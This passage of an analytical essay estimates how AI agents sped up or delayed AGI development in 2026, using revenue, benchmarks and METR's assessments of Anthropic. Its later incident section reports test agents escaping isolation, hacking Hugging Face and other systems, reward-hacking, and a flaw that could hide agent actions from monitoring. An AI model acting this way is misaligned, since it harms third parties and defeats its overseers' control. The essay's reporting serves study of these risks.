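These figures allow a rough estimate of what agent revenue is worth to Anthropic. The company's revenue run-rate rose by $72 billion between the end of 2025 and the end of October 2026. If half of that increase came from agents, they added $36 billion a year. If about two-thirds of the $70.7 billion due over the coming year goes to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of 2026, research computing will account for about $47 billion.

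The share of the extra revenue that pays for research is the most uncertain number, so the example uses two values. Anthropic spent 36 cents on research computing for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the higher assumption is that each extra dollar from agents also adds 36 cents to that spending. The lower assumption is 12 cents, because investors would have paid for most of the research anyway.

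Let $C$ be the planned research computing for the year, $R$ the extra revenue, $s$ the share of it that pays for research, and $g$ the factor by which computing grows in a year. Without the extra revenue, Anthropic would reach the same level of research computing later by

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{C}{C - sR}\right)}{\ln g}$$

With computing growing fourfold a year, the results are as follows.

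| Share of extra revenue spent on research computing | Amount | Research computing without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | $13.0 billion | $34 billion | 2.8 months |
| 12% | $4.3 billion | $43 billion | 0.8 months |

A year of agent revenue brings Anthropic's research computing forward by between three and a half weeks and three months. The effect on the date of AGI is probably smaller, because research also needs ideas, staff and good training tasks, and none of these grows in proportion to spending on chips. Competition reduces the effect further, because factories can make only so many chips each year, and if Anthropic had bought fewer, other AI developers would have bought many of the chips it left.

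Investors' money could make the effect larger. Anthropic raised $95 billion in February and May, about twice the $47 billion in the example. If agents made those rounds possible, and the money leads manufacturers to build chips that nobody would otherwise have ordered, the investment could do more to bring AGI forward than a year of sales. Most of those chips would arrive from 2027 onwards, so the effect could not yet appear in the 2026 accounts.

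## Whether AI progress sped up after 2024, and how much agents explain

If agents have brought AGI closer, AI should be improving faster than it would have without them. Researchers can measure only the actual pace of progress, not what it would have been without agents. Progress sped up in 2024 on two widely used measures, and evidence from inside Anthropic points to a further speedup since late 2025. Coding agents came too late to have caused the 2024 speedup. They probably caused a substantial part of the later one, although researchers disagree about how much.

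### Measuring the pace

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is a poor guide over several years, because early models score close to zero on a hard test and later models score close to 100% on an easy one. The index estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using an S-shaped curve like the one behind METR's time horizon:

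$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

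On this scale, the best model improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. These are some of the record scores that Epoch AI lists:

| Date | Best model so far | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
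| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

Epoch estimates that progress accelerated by 90%, but that figure is imprecise. The record rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out, so the estimated earlier pace of 8 points a year depends heavily on older models such as GPT-3.5, and Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Leaving out the older models would make the acceleration look larger, however, so there is little doubt that the pace rose.

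Epoch finds that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would cut its doubling time from seven months to five. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The latest horizons are the hardest to measure because most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that even an expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026.

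METR's tasks are agent tasks, mostly in software. A company that trains its models on similar work can lengthen their time horizon without making them any better at translation or law. The index covers a wider range of tasks, so an acceleration in both is better evidence than one in the horizon alone. Epoch AI tested four measures by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four had sped up relative to a straight line starting in 2023: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Mathematics problems aren't agent tasks, so practice at agent tasks can't be the whole explanation.

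But the "90% faster" figure depends on how Epoch constructed its scale, and another reasonable scale could give a different percentage. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

### Why agents didn't start it

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, between Epoch AI's two dates for the acceleration (April for the index and October for the time horizon). The April date may not be exact, because Epoch looks for a single moment when the pace changed, and the real change may have been gradual. The individual scores point more directly to reasoning models. The record rose by ten points between May and December 2024, but the best model that wasn't a reasoning model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accounted for less than two of them.

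A newer analysis from Epoch AI comes closest to estimating how much each cause contributed. Since September 2024 the record score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have improved by 6. The difference of 8 points is probably too high an estimate of reasoning's contribution, because AI companies moved staff and chips to reasoning models once these started outperforming the others. Without o1, the other models would probably have improved faster. The comparison also counts several overlapping changes as one cause: reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, more computing power for each answer and, from o3 onwards, training on agent tasks.

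Coding agents are easier to rule out as the cause of the 2024 acceleration. A commenter named Popst points out that the acceleration began at least 18 months before coding agents helped researchers much, which Popst dates to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex in the autumn of 2025. The evidence for that date is anecdotal, but even Anthropic's preview of Claude Code came out ten months after the acceleration began in April 2024.

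Popst also suspects that the acceleration is temporary, because companies were expanding expensive new training methods from a very low base. A company that spends 5% as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training can increase that spending tenfold while raising its total training bill by only 43%. The next tenfold increase would quadruple the bill. *METR Time Horizons* raises a similar possibility, that the computing power companies use to run their models may be lifting the time horizon temporarily.

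Training on agent tasks could have contributed to progress from 2025, but it didn't cause a second visible acceleration in released models. Epoch describes their progress since September 2024 as a straight line. Agent training may have kept progress from slowing as the early gains from reasoning ran out. The index can't show whether it did this or added little, because no leading company published a matching series of models trained without agent tasks.

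### Trials with programmers

Whether agents sped up later research depends first on whether they speed up programming. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long the work took. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

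METR started a larger trial that August, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI appeared to reduce the returning developers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%. Both confidence intervals included no effect, and the one for returning developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

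Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% of that time. The other two each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the eight short tasks to a trial, it will measure a saving of 5%. Across all ten, AI cuts her work from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. But the larger figure is misleading if, without AI, she would have skipped the two long tasks and lost very little.

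There were smaller problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and its progress report says that newer models cause "material acceleration".

Epoch AI avoided the problem of recruiting volunteers by studying finished code. It looked at 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each accepted change without AI. It then added up the estimates for each contributor's working days.

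| Quarter | Working days studied | Days with at least 12 hours of work | Days with at least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first row is unreliable because 2% of 101 days is only two days. The clearest increase came after the end of 2025, when the share of days containing more work than anyone could do by hand rose from 1% to 8% in two quarters. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so the percentages are uncertain. The trend is more convincing because the same models judged every quarter. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something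 different. The developer's 66% is misleading for the same reason.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though the median estimate for the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI than without it. The survey respondents and trial participants were different groups, but METR had already found in the trial that developers' own estimates could be quite unreliable.

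### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Timelines depend more on researchers at AI companies than on open-source developers. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code as before. A July note by METR (2026) estimated what this meant for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas gives

$$M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

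where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. The other models in the note also gave more than twofold.

That result depends on whether the extra code is as valuable as the old. Suppose every project takes fixed and equal amounts of time for coding and other work, and coding becomes instantaneous. Researchers can then spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which requires only twice as much code. If they write eight times as much, either the extra code partly replaces other work or much of it is worth less than before. Kwa, the METR researcher who made the calculation, assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, which rules out the second possibility. Kwa presented the note as a personal opinion and said that others at METR disagreed.

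Anthropic tracks a different quantity, the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, puts that share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. If people had done the other 74% at their old speed, research could have been at most 1.35 times as fast as before. But AI also helps with work that people lead, and Anthropic's staff told METR that this help accounted for most of the acceleration. The 26% share is therefore a poor measure of how much research sped up.

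In a public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

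A METR team then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Mowshowitz quotes the team's November 2026 conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

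Outsiders can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration is also hard to see in released models. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at those could argue for one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

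The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Some of the doubling may therefore be specific to Anthropic, but the date of AGI depends on the best model from any company.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, those using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR (2026) had already objected to this kind of evidence in its review of the company's February risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Even if the employees are right, a twelvefold gain in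 productivity with only a twofold gain in progress would mean that something other than staff time now limits research.

### How much of that is due to AI

Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The remaining possible cause is growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become faster, it has good reason to buy more of this computing power, because they have more ideas to test. Allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

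Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on research labour $L$, whether human or AI, and computing power for research $K$:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research computing, so that progress is exactly twice as fast. AI's share of the increase can correctly be calculated as either 46% or 63%. Doubling labour alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, which gives AI 46% of the increase. Doubling computing alone would have made it 1.37 times as fast, which leaves 63% for AI. The figures differ because each input makes the other more useful, so part of the gain comes from having both, and no data could assign that part to one of them.

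Tadepalli also answers a narrower question than whether agents shortened timelines. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because agents had made its researchers faster, or because customers were paying for agents, then those experiments are partly due to agents too. Agents could then account for well over half the acceleration, even if AI's direct help accounts for less than half.

The agents that Anthropic's own engineers use also take up chips that could run experiments. In Greenblatt's model, agents that make labour 20% more productive are worth running as long as they use less than 20% of the research computing. Their actual share is probably lower. Suppose Anthropic's staff cost $200 million a month, an invented figure, and its engineers use another $200 million of Claude at customer prices. If running Claude costs 15% of the customer price, that use would cost Anthropic about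 $30 million. Anthropic was spending about $1 billion a month on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so the agents would take about 3% of it. Even with five times as much use, their share would be about 15%, still below the 20% limit.

### From faster work to an earlier date

Let $s$ be the speed of research labour compared with its speed without AI, and let $\lambda$ be how strongly progress responds to that speed. The progress gained in a year, measured in months at the old pace, is

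$$12 \times (s^{\lambda} - 1)$$

If only labour limits progress, $\lambda$ is 1, and a 20% speed-up in labour for a year gains 2.4 months. If progress grows only with the square root of labour speed, because experiments and chips also limit it, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the gain is about 1.1 months. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives about 1.3 months. The table applies the first two assumptions to the estimates above.

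| If all research labour changed speed as much as in… | Speed | Labour alone limits progress | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 0.84 | −1.9 months | −1.0 month |
| METR's second trial, new developers | 1.04 | +0.5 months | +0.2 months |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22 | +2.6 months | +1.3 months |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic | 2.83 | +22 months | +8.2 months |

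The rows based on trials probably exaggerate how much the same tools speed up research, because coding is only part of the job. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes them 20% faster at it, they work only 9% faster overall. Even if labour alone limits progress, that speedup gives just over a month.

METR's assessment of Anthropic measures progress directly, so it doesn't require a guess about $\lambda$. If the pace doubled for a year, the company gained 12 extra months of progress. AI's help accounts for 9.6 of those months at METR's 80%, and for less than six on Tadepalli's view. When METR includes other companies, it gets 1.4 times the earlier pace, which gives a total gain of 4.8 months, with 3.8 due to AI at METR's percentage and less than 2.4 on Tadepalli's view. All these figures are somewhat high, because AI contributed less at the start of the year. They also apply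 to well-specified tasks, and real research may have gained less. Even so, most of them exceed the one to three months of research computing that a year of agent revenue was worth to Anthropic.

These gains could grow if each model speeds up work on the next. Some people call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for research without human involvement. In a July note, METR (2026) avoids the term and asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop and then makes research 40% faster. If the next equally large improvement requires 50% more research, it will take almost 13 months, and progress will slow despite the help. If it requires only 20% more, it will take just over ten months, and later improvements will come faster still if the pattern continues.

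METR's team saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

Mowshowitz writes that the assessment led many people to expect AGI sooner. He changed his own forecast only slightly, because he had already expected most of what METR found. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* had expected a twofold speed-up around early 2028. The assessment gave forecasters like these a reason to move their dates earlier. Someone who agrees with Popst that companies are using up a temporary source of gains has a reason to choose a later date. People therefore changed their forecasts by different amounts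 in response to the same events at Anthropic, depending on what they had believed before.

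## The agent incidents and training pauses of 2026

Agents sped up research at the leading AI companies in 2026, but they also gave those companies reasons to stop some of it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused parts of their training. The pauses are the best evidence so far that agents can also delay AI development.

### What the agents did

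OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. These models had weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

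None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the test also checks how an agent found its answer, though OpenAI's version did not.

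Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the extent of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs.

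The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says an outside testing environment had internet access by mistake. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test, in which the testers had deliberately given it access.

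### What the companies stopped

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. The main interruptions that followed at the two companies were these:

| Company | What it held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | after 20 July | two weeks |
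| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | 39 days, if the hold began on 20 July |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | after the July incidents | ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | after the July incidents | several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
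| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October | shelved |

OpenAI announced the first two in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date when the large run restarted, when OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, which The Tribune quotes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

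The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

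OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision kept the model from customers, but would not by itself have stopped research or prevented OpenAI from training a successor.

Some work had slowed before any of these incidents. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and paused most new product features. Anthropic would therefore probably have lost some research time in 2026 even without the agent break-ins.

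### Weeks of pause and months of acceleration

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. By comparison, a year of agent revenue brought Anthropic's research computing forward by roughly one to three months, and estimates of how much AI assistance adds to a year's progress range from about two months to almost ten. Subtracting 25 days from any of these figures would be misleading, partly because researchers kept working during the pauses.

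OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows what happened to the chips in one case. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its next flagship model, after early evidence that the model might reach "Critical", the level for the most dangerous cyber abilities in the company's own safety framework. Over the following week, the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that, before the restriction,

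$$\frac{\text{GPUs on other models}}{\text{GPUs on Astra}} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.592}{0.172} \approx 2.9$$

Astra was therefore using about a quarter of the GPUs, and total use fell by only about 2%. The loss to research was probably greater, since OpenAI presumably assigned those GPUs to Astra because it expected the best results from that work. The two-week pause was more disruptive. Reinforcement learning fell sharply, and most of the Astra work that continued between 20 July and 6 August was for testing new safety and security measures.

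A company can also make up part of a delay afterwards, because new chips keep arriving during it. Suppose OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold a year and the hold on its largest run lasted 39 days. OpenAI would have about 16% more computing power when the hold ended. If the run could use all of it, a run planned for 90 days would take about 78, and OpenAI would recover 12 of the 39 days.

Customers would have had trouble noticing the hold, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. The hold applied to a run for later versions of Astra, so its effect would appear in their release dates. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of the development and release of the first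 version, but doesn't say by how much.

The new safeguards could end up costing as much time as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If monitored work makes up half of its research computing, which is an invented figure, monitoring leaves about 9% less for research. With computing growing fourfold a year, that sets research back by

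$$12 \times \frac{\ln 1.1}{\ln 4} \approx 0.8 \text{ months}$$

This is about 25 days, the same as the two pauses combined. The setback lasts as long as the monitoring does, but it doesn't grow from year to year.

The delays and the gains were also mostly at different companies. OpenAI did most of the pausing, while the estimates of acceleration come from Anthropic. A pause at OpenAI delays AGI only if OpenAI would have built it first or if competitors slow down too. If a competitor is two weeks behind and keeps working, a pause of more than two weeks at OpenAI puts the competitor ahead.

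The standard objection to agents is that they leave less time to prepare, and 25 days of pause could be worth more for preparation than 25 ordinary days. During the first pause, OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment. Safety work therefore sped up while some capability research stopped, which would not happen if progress were merely slower.

### Calls to slow down

Many people inside the companies wanted a longer or more general slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of AI companies, had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the signatures made by akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, and that it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

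Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described "pacing" as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. This need not mean a fixed delay. She considered OpenAI's pause a good sign, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees the companies will take the time they need.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (quoted in International Business Times, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*). Another was the Hugging Face incident. He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually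 a global agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators.

Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also agreed that AI development should slow down. They did not agree on everything. Amodei wanted exemptions from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate, while Altman thought companies could start without exemptions or new legislation. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

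Altman also said that day that, because of safety concerns, OpenAI would not go public in 2026. A later listing could leave the company with less money for chips. But OpenAI's finance chief had already told employees that 2027 was the earliest likely date, so Altman's decision may not have delayed the listing.

Critics questioned who would benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing a stock market listing. A company in the lead has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. That is a good reason for someone else to set the rules, though it doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

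The strongest resistance came from President Trump, who rejected pacing, arguing that it would give China an advantage. On 14 September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, adds that neither Altman nor Musk publicly defended Amodei's proposal over the next three days.

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed the pauses on themselves and decided when to end them. Their promises about evaluators are also voluntary, and the evaluators' job is to check and report, so each company still decides whether to stop. Anthropic's safety policy is no stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the policy includes a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "no hard commitments".

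Government action was modest. On 3 September two members of Congress introduced a first measure, which Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) calls "largely symbolic". The Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos the same day, but the ban covers only the use of that model and doesn't restrict the training of new ones.

### Whether visible capability changed policy

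Christiano argued in 2023 that governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. The companies' behaviour in 2026 fits a similar pattern. Many technology leaders had opposed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but several of them now supported slowing down. Amodei's explanation was that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks.

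The break-ins were only part of what changed the companies' minds. Anthropic started its security work in April because of what Mythos could do. In June, before the break-ins became public, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. OpenAI restricted Astra in August because of test results. More capable models would probably have led to some slowing even if every test had stayed contained.

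Trump's response is evidence against Christiano's claim, which has been more accurate about developers than about the US government. By mid-September OpenAI had publicly rated a model as critically dangerous in cybersecurity and its agents had attacked real companies, but Trump still opposed slowing down. His stated reason suggests that visible capability can also make governments less willing to slow down, because the more powerful AI looks, the worse it seems to let China get ahead. Christiano could reply that two months is too short a test for governments, which usually take longer than companies to act.

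His assumption that AI developers already knew their models well also looks weaker now. Some OpenAI staff saw the warning signs in May, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't understand them, so better information would have helped OpenAI itself.

### Whether products had anything to do with it

Whether these delays offset any of the acceleration from agent products depends on which agents caused them. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part and was running without its normal safeguards. In OpenAI's later tests on the same kind of task, using ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident could therefore have happened even if no company had ever sold an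 agent, as long as companies still trained agents and tested their hacking ability.

Training is a more likely cause than sales. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem, because a model that earns reward by cheating in training may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 of its own environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model before that training and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Since Anthropic used only flawed environments, the experiment shows that such environments can produce this behaviour, but not how much they contributed in July. Anthropic doesn't think they were the only cause.

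Products may still have made the incidents more likely. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and demand for better coding agents was one reason to hurry. But the companies also wanted agents for their own research and would have built many of the same environments anyway. Without products to sell, they would probably have trained agents more slowly, and similar break-ins and pauses might have come later.
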